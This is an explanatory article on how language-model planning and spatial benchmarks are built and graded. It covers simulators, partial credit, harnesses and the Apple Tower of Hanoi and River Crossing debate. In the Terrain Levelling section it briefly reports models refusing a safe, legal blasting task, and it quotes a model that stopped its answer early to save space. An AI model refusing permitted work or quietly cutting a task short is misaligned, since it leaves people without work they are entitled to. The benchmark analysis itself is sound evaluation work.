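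The results on eight domains show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can produce long, valid plans under several different sets of rules. But eight domains are too few to give a firm ranking, because the leader depends on which ones the organisers included. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201, and without Spanner it would lead by 204 to 200.

A total score can also combine different abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed small open models' answers to 1,040 planning questions. Some questions concern a single step, such as whether the hand can pick up A in a given state. Others concern everything that could happen, such as whether A must be clear at some point in every valid plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers to the first kind of question but barely affected answers to the second.

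The best-fitting formula multiplies a language model's chance of success on the step-by-step part of a question by its chance on the part about possibilities. If these chances are 90% and 30%, the model answers correctly 27% of the time, and perfecting the step-by-step part raises this only to 30%. But the evidence for two abilities is modest, because this formula correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for a formula with a single ability.

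Travel itineraries can test planning in which distance matters. *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the coordinates of hotels and attractions in Philadelphia and asked for itineraries with little unnecessary travel. The models' routes were 15% to 38% longer than necessary. The models improved mostly when the prompt stated in words which places were close together, which left little spatial reasoning to do. The models tested were older ones, including GPT-4o and o1, and a current model could calculate the distances itself.

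### Partial credit for a plan

VAL's verdict is all or nothing, so a plan that delivers 49 of 50 packages fails. Vira and Harris use a graded score for Hyper-Snake. The snake starts in a given cell and moves one step at a time along one dimension of the grid. It may not hit a wall or enter a cell that it has already visited. It should collect all the food and visit as many cells as possible. The score is

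share of the open cells visited / (1 + number of food items missed)

On a 5 × 5 grid without walls, a snake that visits 20 of the 25 cells and misses one item of food scores 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. A snake that eats everything but stops after visiting only 10 cells also scores 0.4. Because the same score can result from different failures, a tester who wants to know what went wrong should report coverage and missed food separately. Vira and Harris also list collecting all the food among the grader's checks, which seems to conflict with a formula that gives credit to a snake that misses some.

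When the grid contains walls, the grader divides the score by 0.98. Some allowance is necessary because walls can make it impossible to visit every open cell. In one prompt, the grid has four dimensions with 5 cells in each, or 625 cells, and three of them are walls. A cell is even or odd according to the sum of its coordinates. Every step changes one coordinate by 1, so the snake alternates between even and odd cells. There are 313 even cells, and the walls reduce the number of odd cells from 312 to 309. The snake starts on an even cell, so it can visit at most 309 odd cells and 310 even ones, or 619 of the 622 open cells. With the adjustment, 610 cells and the food are enough for full marks.

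This task also requires foresight. The food is in a corner where three of the four neighbouring cells are walls, so a snake that enters can't leave and has to save the food for last. Going straight to the food takes 17 cells and scores about 3%, while covering almost every other cell and never eating scores about 50%.

Without tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.7% over all the grids, Gemini 3 Pro 36.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.0%. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 95.6%, but the other two models' scores fell. Results were nearly perfect in two dimensions, between 40% and 50% in four to six, and very poor in seven or more. Grids with more dimensions also require more writing, since each cell in a ten-dimensional grid takes ten numbers.

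One of the grids has 1,024 cells, arranged in ten dimensions with two cells along each. People can't picture ten dimensions, but a snake can fill the grid by following a Gray code, a standard ordering of binary numbers in which each number differs from the one before it by one digit. For three digits, the order is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. A few lines of code can produce the list for ten digits, though the route may have to be adapted for food, walls or an awkward starting cell.

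## Grading by running a simulation

VAL relies on a fixed list of effects for each action, but digging a ditch has no such list. The same ditch may drain a field, flood the next one or do nothing, depending on the slope of the ground, where the rain falls and what else the model has dug. A verifier can check that the ditch lies inside the field, but the tester needs a simulator to find out where the water goes.

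A grader that uses a simulator usually works through five steps:

1. Parse the reply into a list of actions.
2. Apply the actions to the starting world.
3. Run the world until nothing moves any more.
4. Measure the final state, for example by counting lakes.
5. Turn the measurements into a score.

If each action has to take effect before the next one starts, the grader repeats steps 2 and 3 for every action.

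### Catching rainwater

In Fluid Simulation, one of the planning tasks in the Spatial Competence Benchmark, the model shapes the ground so that rain collects in a required way. Vira and Harris use a square grid of cells, eight layers high, with rock in layers 0 to 2 and air above. The model adds or removes rectangular blocks of rock. Unsupported rock then falls, and the simulator drops thousands of cells of rain, mostly at the centre.

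The prompt contains all the rules for water. A drop falls until it lands on rock or water, then moves to the nearest empty cell it can reach in the layer below. If there is no such cell, it stays where it is. Water that touches the sides or the bottom of the world is lost.

Vira and Harris give an example in which the model puts a 5 × 5 slab of rock on the ground, in layer 3, and cuts a 3 × 3 hole in the middle. The first nine drops fill the hole. The tenth lands on top of the water. The nearest empty cell in the layer below is now outside the wall, so the drop runs over the side and off the edge of the world, leaving 9 cells of water in the ring.

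One of the eleven targets is exactly 100 cells of water. A ring around a 10 × 10 hole has room for exactly 100, and any further rain should run off, but the rule about the nearest empty cell can keep the hole from filling. Suppose all the rain lands on one of the four middle cells of the hole, and distance is the number of sideways steps. The farthest corner of the hole is 10 steps away, while the ground outside a wall one cell thick is only 6 steps away. Water therefore spills over the wall before it reaches the corners, and the hole stops filling at 59 to 75 cells, depending on how the program breaks ties.

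Because some rain falls away from the centre, stray drops may eventually fill the corners. A safer answer is a tank with a 5 × 5 hole, four layers deep, and walls two cells thick. It also holds 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 cells. If the rain falls on the middle of the hole, each corner is 4 steps from that point and the outside is 5, so the tank fills completely before it overflows. The grader counts only the water, so it can accept either shape.

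Other targets also depend on choosing the right shape. For example, a lake must be at least 6 cells deep, but there are only five layers above the ground, so the model has to dig as well as build walls.

Without tools, GPT-5.2 got full marks on all eleven Fluid Simulation targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 68.2%. The same models averaged 50.0%, 27.5% and 39.0% across the benchmark's planning tasks. Vira and Harris say the models did well because a single construction can be enough. Once a basin has the right shape and position, the rain fills it, and the model can work out the final state without following each drop. None of the human-written reference answers needs more than 12 operations. Fluid Simulation is therefore closer to designing an object than to planning a long sequence of steps, even though a simulator grades it.

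When the models could also run Python and search the web, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 72.7%, but Sonnet 4.5's fell to 60.6% and GPT-5.2's to 84.1%. Changes of this size could be luck, because each target is worth 9 percentage points and each model had one attempt. Code ought to help, since the rain rules are short enough to program.

### Levelling ground with explosives

All three models scored 0 on Terrain Levelling, with and without tools. The model gets a map of heights between 0 and 10 and returns an ordered list of blasts, each with a position and a depth, to create the largest possible flat area for a city. Each blast lowers one cell by the stated depth and turns the rock into loose spheres, four for each unit of depth. The spheres roll and collide in PyBullet, a physics engine, until they come to rest, and the grader raises the ground there. The next blast starts from the new terrain.

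A row of five cells with heights 5, 3, 1, 3 and 5 shows why earlier blasts matter. A blast of depth 1 lowers the second cell to 2, and the rock rolls into the middle cell and raises it to 2 as well. The heights are now 5, 2, 2, 3 and 5. The same blast on the fourth cell lowers it to 2, but now the rock has no lower cell to roll into, so its four spheres have to settle on three level cells. If each sphere raises one cell by a quarter of a unit, they can't spread evenly, and at least two neighbouring cells will differ by 0.25 or more, which exceeds the grader's limit of 0.2.

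The score compares the largest flat area before the blasting, B, with the largest flat area afterwards, A, on a map of N cells:

score = (A − B) / min(N/2, N − B)

One starting map has N = 16 × 16 = 256 cells, and its largest flat area is B = 5 cells. The smaller of N/2 and N − B is 128, so full marks require a flat area of 5 + 128 = 133 cells, just over half the map.

| Reply for this map | Largest flat area afterwards | Score |
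|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to discuss explosives | No simulation | 0 |
| The blasts break up the existing flat area | 3 cells | 0, because scores can't be negative |
| The blasts move a lot of rock but leave the ground rough | 5 cells | 0 |
| The blasts add one flat cell | 6 cells | 0.8% |
| The blasts add 13 flat cells | 18 cells | 10.2% |
| The blasts level half the map | 133 cells | 100% |

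Vira and Harris attribute the zeros to dynamics over several steps that the model can't query. This could mean that a model doesn't foresee that loose rock will collect in the valleys, or that it does foresee this but can't calculate where each sphere will stop, which no engineer could do on paper either. The prompt includes a worked example of rock rolling downhill, but that helps much less than the complete rules for water. The Python tool didn't solve this problem because it let the models run their own code but not the tester's simulator.

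The reference solver suggests that the task doesn't require predicting where individual rocks land. It places charges of depth 1 on every cell above height 8, working from the lowest of these cells up to the peaks. It then repeats this with lower thresholds until it reaches the median height, moving rock into the valleys layer by layer. The more obvious plan, one deep charge at the top of a mountain, achieves little because most of the rock falls back into the hole. A model that knew the layered method could have written a reasonable plan without any feedback. The models' scores of zero are hard to interpret because Vira and Harris describe the solver without giving its score. If it levels half the map, the models missed a workable strategy, but if it gains only a few cells, the task may be close to impossible under this scoring rule.

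The definition of "flat" is also unclear. At one point, Vira and Harris require each cell's height to be within 0.2 units of a neighbour's in the region, so a city may contain a cliff if a gentle slope connects the top to the bottom. On the largest map, which is 48 cells wide, a steady ramp could rise by 47 × 0.2 = 9.4 units and still count as flat. Their list of grading steps instead requires all heights in the region to be within 0.2 units of each other, which makes the task far harder and would allow only two adjacent cells of that ramp.

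Vira and Harris score refusals as 0 because blasting for civil engineering is safe and legal, and they describe the task as also testing the models' guardrails. A refusal is a failure for a customer who needs a blasting plan, but it isn't evidence of how well the model reasons about terrain. A tester can separate the possible explanations for a low score by counting refusals and invalid plans, publishing the scores of the reference solver and of random blasts, and rerunning the test with access to the simulator. If a model still scores 0 when it is given the simulated results of its blasts, the missing simulator isn't the main reason.

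### How the simulated world should behave

A tester can state simple rules in full, but such rules can conflict with what a model has learned about the real world. Suppose a model in Fluid Simulation digs a shaft two layers deep, with a tunnel one cell high leading sideways from the bottom. Real water would run into the tunnel, but the prompt's rules, taken literally, allow a drop to move only to a cell in the layer below. The first drop therefore stays at the bottom of the shaft, the second comes to rest on top of it, and the tunnel stays dry.

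This matters because two of the eleven targets ask for underground lakes. A model that relies on ordinary knowledge of water would get the tunnel wrong, while one that follows the stated rules would get it right. If the simulator's code lets water spread sideways, the first model would be graded right and the second wrong. The tester can catch such a mismatch by working out a few small cases by hand from the prompt, such as the dry tunnel and the 10 × 10 ring, and running them through the simulator.

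A simulation with realistic physics conflicts less with everyday knowledge, but it still covers only part of the world. In Terrain Levelling, rock that rolls off the map disappears, so a model could make space by pushing rubble over the edge, while a real contractor would have to pay to have it removed. Whether this is a clever solution or a loophole depends on the rules stated in the prompt.

Physics engines can also be sensitive to tiny differences. A rock that starts a millimetre further left may roll down the other side of a ridge, so a plan can succeed through a lucky bounce. Vira and Harris use a fixed random seed for each size of map, which gives every model the same terrain, and they store simulation results between runs. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether a plan would still work if the rocks started in slightly different places. A tester can check this by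 rerunning each plan with small random shifts and averaging the scores.

Then there is the number of attempts. Vira and Harris allow one, with no chance to correct it, so the model has to foresee the result. With several attempts, the score rises even if the model learns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

chance of succeeding at least once in five. If the tester counts the best of five, a rise from 10% to 41% is no evidence of learning from feedback. A useful comparison is a second run in which the model gets five attempts but never sees what happened.

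### Practice before the test

*AA-Robotics-Sim* separates practice from scored attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks in which a language model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model works as a coding agent, writing and running programs to move the robot. For each task, it gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It is then scored on ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details, keeping only the files it wrote during practice, such as notes and code. Each scored episode starts from a fresh copy of those files, so nothing the model learns in one carries over to the next.

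Most of the success rules concern the final state. A box has to rest on the right shelf with the robot's hands away from it. In the coffee task, at least 150 millilitres of water must go through the dripper, with no more than 5% spilled. In the piano task, the last keys pressed have to match the melody, so the robot can still pass after playing wrong notes at the start.

| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
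|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

The two columns differ because failed episodes can earn partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra's 39 failed episodes averaged about 26 points out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.2's 57 averaged about 25. The two-episode gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol is too small to show that either is more reliable.

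Success depended heavily on the task. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of those four tasks, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six. Across all the models, a total of five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

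These failures are hard to interpret as failures of spatial reasoning. A model may locate the shirt and the drum precisely and still be unable to close three fingers around cloth. Similarly, in the chess task, the robot has to play a move that gives checkmate, and a model that finds the move but drops the piece fails just like one that never found it. A tester could separate these two failures by asking the model to write down its move before the robot starts.

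A score after practice also reflects both what the model could do at the start and what it learned. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports an attempt to isolate the learning. Models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. In the usual setup, a model plays ten times and knows that only the last two games count. When the software shortens the record of earlier play, the model can keep specific information only in its notes.

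Epoch AI uses the better of the last two scores as the main result, which raises it slightly through luck. If a model's scores varied evenly between 10 and 20 and never improved, a single game would average 15 and the better of two would average 16.7. The main result should therefore be compared with the better of the first two games. The form of a model's notes also affects how much it can improve. In Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, Claude Opus 4.6 builds structures from blocks over several episodes and carries a running summary from one to the next. If the summary leaves out why a tower fell, the model can't use that information in its next attempt.

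### Writing a simulator of one's own

A model that can write code can build a copy of a test's environment and try out its plans there. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, makes this difficult by not stating the rules or the goal. The model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to find out the rest by acting. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people playing for the first time.

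In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against the game so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in an ordinary run. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which may account for part of the gain but is unlikely to explain all 82 points. Most of the gain probably comes from the harness, the software that controls the model's input, memory and actions between calls.

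Memory alone can change a score substantially. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model got that score in the standard harness but reached 99.9% on the same games when an adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. An interactive score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and testers comparing two models should use the same harness for both or report that the harnesses differ.

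The same approach might work for Terrain Levelling if the tester let the model see the result of each blast. The model could write a rough program for rolling rock, compare its predictions with the real outcome and correct the program. A success would then show that the model can run experiments and write useful code, but not that it can foresee the outcome unaided, which a single attempt without tools tests.

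### Working machines and efficient ones

Puzzle games from the studio Zachtronics already contain a simulator, because the player builds a machine and then watches it run. In TIS-100, the machine is a program spread over a grid of twelve tiny processors that exchange values with their neighbours. The game counts the time steps, processors and instructions a solution uses, and improving one count often worsens another.

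Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 models one scored attempt at each of 55 puzzles. Depending on the puzzle's difficulty, they had 10 to 45 minutes to find a working program and keep improving it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra solved all 55. Wincon also counted the puzzles on which a model found a new trade-off, meaning a solution that no human player's solution tied or beat on all three counts. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 53 puzzles and found new trade-offs on one, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 52 and found them on five.

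Wincon concludes that solving and optimising are different skills. Time management may explain some of the difference, since a model that finds a working program in two minutes has more time to improve it, provided it doesn't stop early. Luck with the test cases is a less likely explanation, because a new trade-off counted only if the solution worked when replayed in a fresh copy of the game and passed 100,000 tests. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 would pass that many random tests only about once in 22,000 tries.

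Opus Magnum is more clearly a spatial game. The player places mechanical arms on a board of hexagons and programs them to grab, turn and join atoms into molecules without collisions. Two arms that work well separately may crash when they run together, so the player has to plan the timing of each movement as well as its path. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, describes Opus Magnum Bench, which tests models on puzzles from the game's campaign. The score depends on whether the machine works and how close its efficiency comes to that of the best human solution. Claude Fable 5 led 17 models with 60.15%.

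That figure could mean that Fable 5 built working machines for nearly every puzzle, but that they were much less efficient than the best players' machines. It could also mean that the model matched the best players on about 60% of the puzzles and failed the rest. In the first case, someone who only needs working machines could already rely on the model. In the second, they would have to test every machine and expect to discard about four in ten.

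## Checking the test before trusting its results

A score can be wrong because of the test rather than the model. In StepGame, for example, part of the models' apparent decline on longer puzzles came from sentence templates with the wrong meaning. Builders can find most faults of this kind before they run a single model:

1. Solve every instance, if possible with a program, and remove any that has no solution.
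2. Send the grader complete replies that should pass and others that should fail.
3. Submit trivial answers, such as an empty list or a copy of the example in the prompt, and note their scores.
4. Work out how long a full answer is and compare that with the model's output limit.
5. Ask someone who didn't write the prompt to solve an instance with nothing else to go on.

A paper that Apple researchers published in June 2025 shows why these checks matter and how much of a result can still hold when critics find faults in the test.

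### Four puzzles from Apple

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests how reasoning models' performance changes as a puzzle grows while its rules stay the same. It uses four puzzles, each with a number N that sets its size.

| Puzzle | Task | N | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 moves |
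| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too | Actor-agent pairs | Depends on N and the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Blocks | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

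Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek-R1 alongside DeepSeek-V3. They also tested a smaller version of R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator carried out the moves, and one illegal move failed the whole reply.

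On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues called the drop in accuracy a collapse and concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

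Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, that the collapse came mainly from the test's design. Lawsen's objections to River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi are very different, and only the first exposes a plain mistake.

### River Crossing

The boat in Apple's test held two people for two or three pairs and three people for larger groups. The first version of the paper included groups of six or more pairs, which can't cross in a three-person boat.

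To see why, suppose there are agents on both banks. Everyone then has to stay in complete pairs, because an actor without their own agent would be next to a rival agent. All six agents start on the left, and the boat can take at most three of them across, which leaves three. At least one complete pair has to bring the boat back, so there are now at least four agents on the left. The boat has room for only one complete pair, so the next crossing leaves three agents and the next return makes it four again. (Sending all the agents back just restarts the puzzle.) The last agents on the left would have to leave together, but four don't fit in the boat. With five pairs, the same steps leave three agents on the left, who do fit.

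A builder could find the fault without this argument, by having a program try every legal crossing. Twelve people and a boat can be on two banks in only 2^13 = 8,192 ways, so the program would quickly find that there is no solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports using this kind of exhaustive search to confirm solution lengths for the same four puzzles. For larger tasks, the builder can keep only the instances that a solver solves. Vira and Harris do this for their closed-loop task, where a model has to visit every open square of a grid once and return to the start. This filtering guarantees that every remaining instance has a solution, but it may also exclude solvable grids that are hard for the solver.

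Every model necessarily scored zero on the impossible instances. The prompt asked how everyone should cross and required a list of boat trips, so even a reply that correctly said the crossing was impossible would be marked wrong. Lawsen writes that models lost marks for recognising this, but gives no example of such a reply.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and ten attempts at each. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. A boat that size makes the puzzle easy, so this does not completely reverse Apple's result. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so no rule can be broken. Solving the puzzle only requires finding this pattern and writing out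 197 crossings, made up of 98 round trips and a final crossing.

The hardest instances for Gemini 2.5 Pro were those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, but few moves along the way are legal. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across boat sizes, and a worse one across different puzzles.

In the current version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues stop at five pairs. They also point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk towers, which need 31 moves, almost every time, yet already failed at three pairs, which need only 11. The impossible instances can't explain that failure. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the failure showed a limit of the models Apple tested rather than of reasoning models in general.

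A model could also pass the two-pair puzzle by copying. Apple's prompt illustrates the answer format with a complete five-move solution for two pairs, the smallest instance in the test. The Tower of Hanoi prompt also contains a full solution for three disks. Submitting each prompt's example as an answer takes a minute and shows which sizes a model can pass without solving anything.

### Replies with a known verdict

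The three-disk example is also a good starting point for testing the grader. Its seven moves are, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2:

1. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2
2. Disk 2 from peg 0 to peg 1
3. Disk 1 from peg 2 to peg 1
4. Disk 3 from peg 0 to peg 2
5. Disk 1 from peg 1 to peg 0
6. Disk 2 from peg 1 to peg 2
7. Disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2

Small changes to this list produce replies that each test a different part of the grader:

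| Reply | Correct verdict | What a different verdict would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The seven moves | Pass | The grader rejects correct answers |
| Disk 1 goes to peg 1 and then to peg 2, followed by moves 2 to 7 | Pass, if any valid solution counts | The grader compares replies with a stored answer or demands the shortest |
| Moves 1 to 6 | Fail, because disk 1 is still on peg 0 | The grader checks the moves but not the goal |
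| Moves 1 and 2 in reverse order | Fail, because disk 2 is under disk 1 | The grader doesn't check which disk is on top |
| Disk 1 to peg 2, then disk 2 to peg 2 | Fail, because disk 2 is larger | The grader doesn't compare sizes |
| An empty list | Fail | The grader treats the absence of illegal moves as success |

Vague wording in the prompt would show up in the second row. Apple's Hanoi prompt requires only a sequence of moves, so a detour is fine. The Blocks World prompt requires the minimum sequence, but the simulator accepts any valid one. Suppose the initial stacks are A-B and C-D, from bottom to top, and the goal is a single stack D-B-C-A. The shortest solution takes seven moves, but an eight-move solution also passes. As Lawsen notes, a model that follows the prompt literally may spend tokens looking for a shortest solution that the grader doesn't require. The Checker Jumping prompt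 also requires the minimum, but this makes no difference because all solutions have the same length. Checkers can't move backwards, and each red one has to pass each blue one exactly once.

The test replies should look like real ones. Shojaee and colleagues' software searches a reply for a list after "moves =", tries other bracketed lists if necessary, and removes comments. A reply that contains only a clean list doesn't test these steps. Better test replies would have prose around the list, include a discarded first attempt, or break off with three dots halfway through.

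### Tower of Hanoi and the length of the answer

Tower of Hanoi has a solution for any number of disks, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gives this as a reason for using no other puzzle. (The guarantee depends on the third peg. The prompt template in *Lost in Context* (2026) leaves the number of pegs open, and with two pegs even two disks would be impossible.)

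The puzzle doesn't require any search either. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk one peg further in a fixed direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. What makes the puzzle hard for a language model is its length. Ten disks need 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, and one wrong move fails the reply. If the model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, then

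P(perfect run) = p^(2^N − 1)

At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model completes the ten-disk puzzle without an error about 36% of the time. The table also shows the approximate answer length, using Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Perfect runs at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
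| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy can drop from 77% to 2% between eight and twelve disks without the model getting any worse at individual moves. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, instead expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, and they found abrupt declines on nine puzzles with models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. But a formula in their paper predicts an abrupt decline on Tower of Hanoi for any solver with a small, constant error rate.

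A constant error rate doesn't fully explain Apple's data, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve disks it made its first error within 50 moves. If the error rate per move were the same, the first error would come at about the same point in both. Unless the difference was luck, the larger tower must have made each move less reliable.

Lawsen argues that models fail because they run out of space or expect to. The table shows that large towers do exceed the available space. A solution for 12 disks fits into the limit of 64,000 tokens, but 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens and 15 need five times the limit, so models were certain to fail at those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all towers above 12 disks. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, where the answer takes only about 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent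 Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* describes a similar test in which no reply reached the limit of 30,000 tokens.

The remaining possibility is that models give up early. Lawsen quotes a reply that did, ending with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Pass-or-fail grading counts this the same as a mistake, but the two are easy to count separately, because a reply that breaks off is a series of legal moves that ends too soon. An illegal move within the first 50 looks like an error rather than a decision to save space.

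The prompt also told models to include "the corresponding complete list of moves" whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and people read this instruction in different ways. If it means writing out the whole list so far after every move, the reasoning for seven disks already takes about 80,000 tokens. If it means writing one full list in the reasoning and another in the answer, 11 disks fit and 12 don't. An earlier version of Lawsen's paper used the first reading, and readers pointed out that the models didn't rewrite the list after every move. A second person reading the prompt beforehand would probably have asked what the instruction meant.

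### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen takes this as a sign that the models' reasoning is intact. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

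Shojaee and colleagues had tried something close to the reverse. They put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The two experiments have consistent results, although the researchers interpret them differently. In both, the models could produce the method or were given it, but failed to carry it out over hundreds of moves. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what the test is for. A program is enough if the goal is to solve a large puzzle, but there is good reason to forbid one when testing whether a model can keep track of a changing arrangement.

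Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the length of a single answer was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks. The success rate still fell as the number of disks grew, with persistent failures from around eight disks, so the output limit can't be the whole explanation. Accumulated errors could still explain much of the decline, because all 255 moves for eight disks have to be right, however many requests they are spread over.

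They also had two copies of the model take turns. This worked worse, and the trouble started at four disks, which need only 15 moves. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. Neither the output limit nor accumulated illegal moves can explain that. The copies may have lost track of where they were in the solution, since the position alone doesn't make it obvious which disk should move next. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets the best strategy in the prompt and writes down each move with the resulting state. The tester can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or recorded the wrong position.

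### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report that their system MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produces one move from the current position. The system repeats the call until one move has k more votes than any other. It discards replies with warning signs, such as a broken format, because they are more likely to contain other mistakes.

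If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance that the wrong move wins is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With p = 99%, the fraction p / (1 − p) is 99. Requiring a lead of three votes gives an error chance of about one in 970,000 per move and a 34% chance of getting all the moves right. Requiring a lead of four lowers the error chance to one in 96 million per move and raises the chance of getting all the moves right to 99%. Without voting, a model with the same 99% accuracy would almost never solve the puzzle with ten disks.

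Meyerson and colleagues used fairly small models without reasoning, and people decided in advance how to divide the task into steps. Their result therefore shows that errors on long runs can be corrected, but not that those models can plan. Newer models can manage long runs without such help. In the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions in a single attempt, more than a ten-disk tower needs.

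*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) builds the checks for solvability and length into the program that generates the problems. A solver looks for solutions to each new problem, and the program skips the problem if there are none. If there are several, the grader accepts any of them. Comparing answers with the solver's solutions works for placing queens on a chessboard, but not for puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, where detours allow endless valid solutions. For those, the grader has to run the moves instead. The generator also estimates the length of the answer and shrinks problems that would take up too much of the model's token limit. For models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it stops Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, whose solution takes about 3,060 tokens at 12 per move and leaves most of the limit for reasoning.

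### Two grading rules for one task

A test's documentation can also contradict itself. In *BeyondBench*, for example, the text says that replies are flagged if they use more than 85% of the token limit, but the pseudocode sets the threshold at 95%. This doesn't affect whether an answer counts as right, but one of the contradictions in the Spatial Competence Benchmark does.

In the curve-fitting task, the model gets a grid divided into two regions, marked "#" and ".", and returns a polynomial f(x, y) that is positive on every "#" cell and zero or negative on every "." cell. Vira and Harris give two rules for grading it. Under the first, a reply passes if all its coefficients are within 1% of those in a reference polynomial. Under the second, the grader evaluates the function at every cell, and the score is the share of cells the function classifies correctly.

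The rules give very different results because many polynomials separate the same regions. For example, an 8 × 8 grid might have x running from 0 to 7, with "#" in the cells where x is 0 to 3, and 3.5 − x as the reference polynomial.

| Reply | Cells right | Score by cells | Score by coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 − x | 64 of 64 | 100% | Pass |
| 7 − 2x | 64 of 64 | 100% | Fail |
| 3.9 − x | 64 of 64 | 100% | Fail |
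| 1 | 32 of 64 | 50% | Fail |

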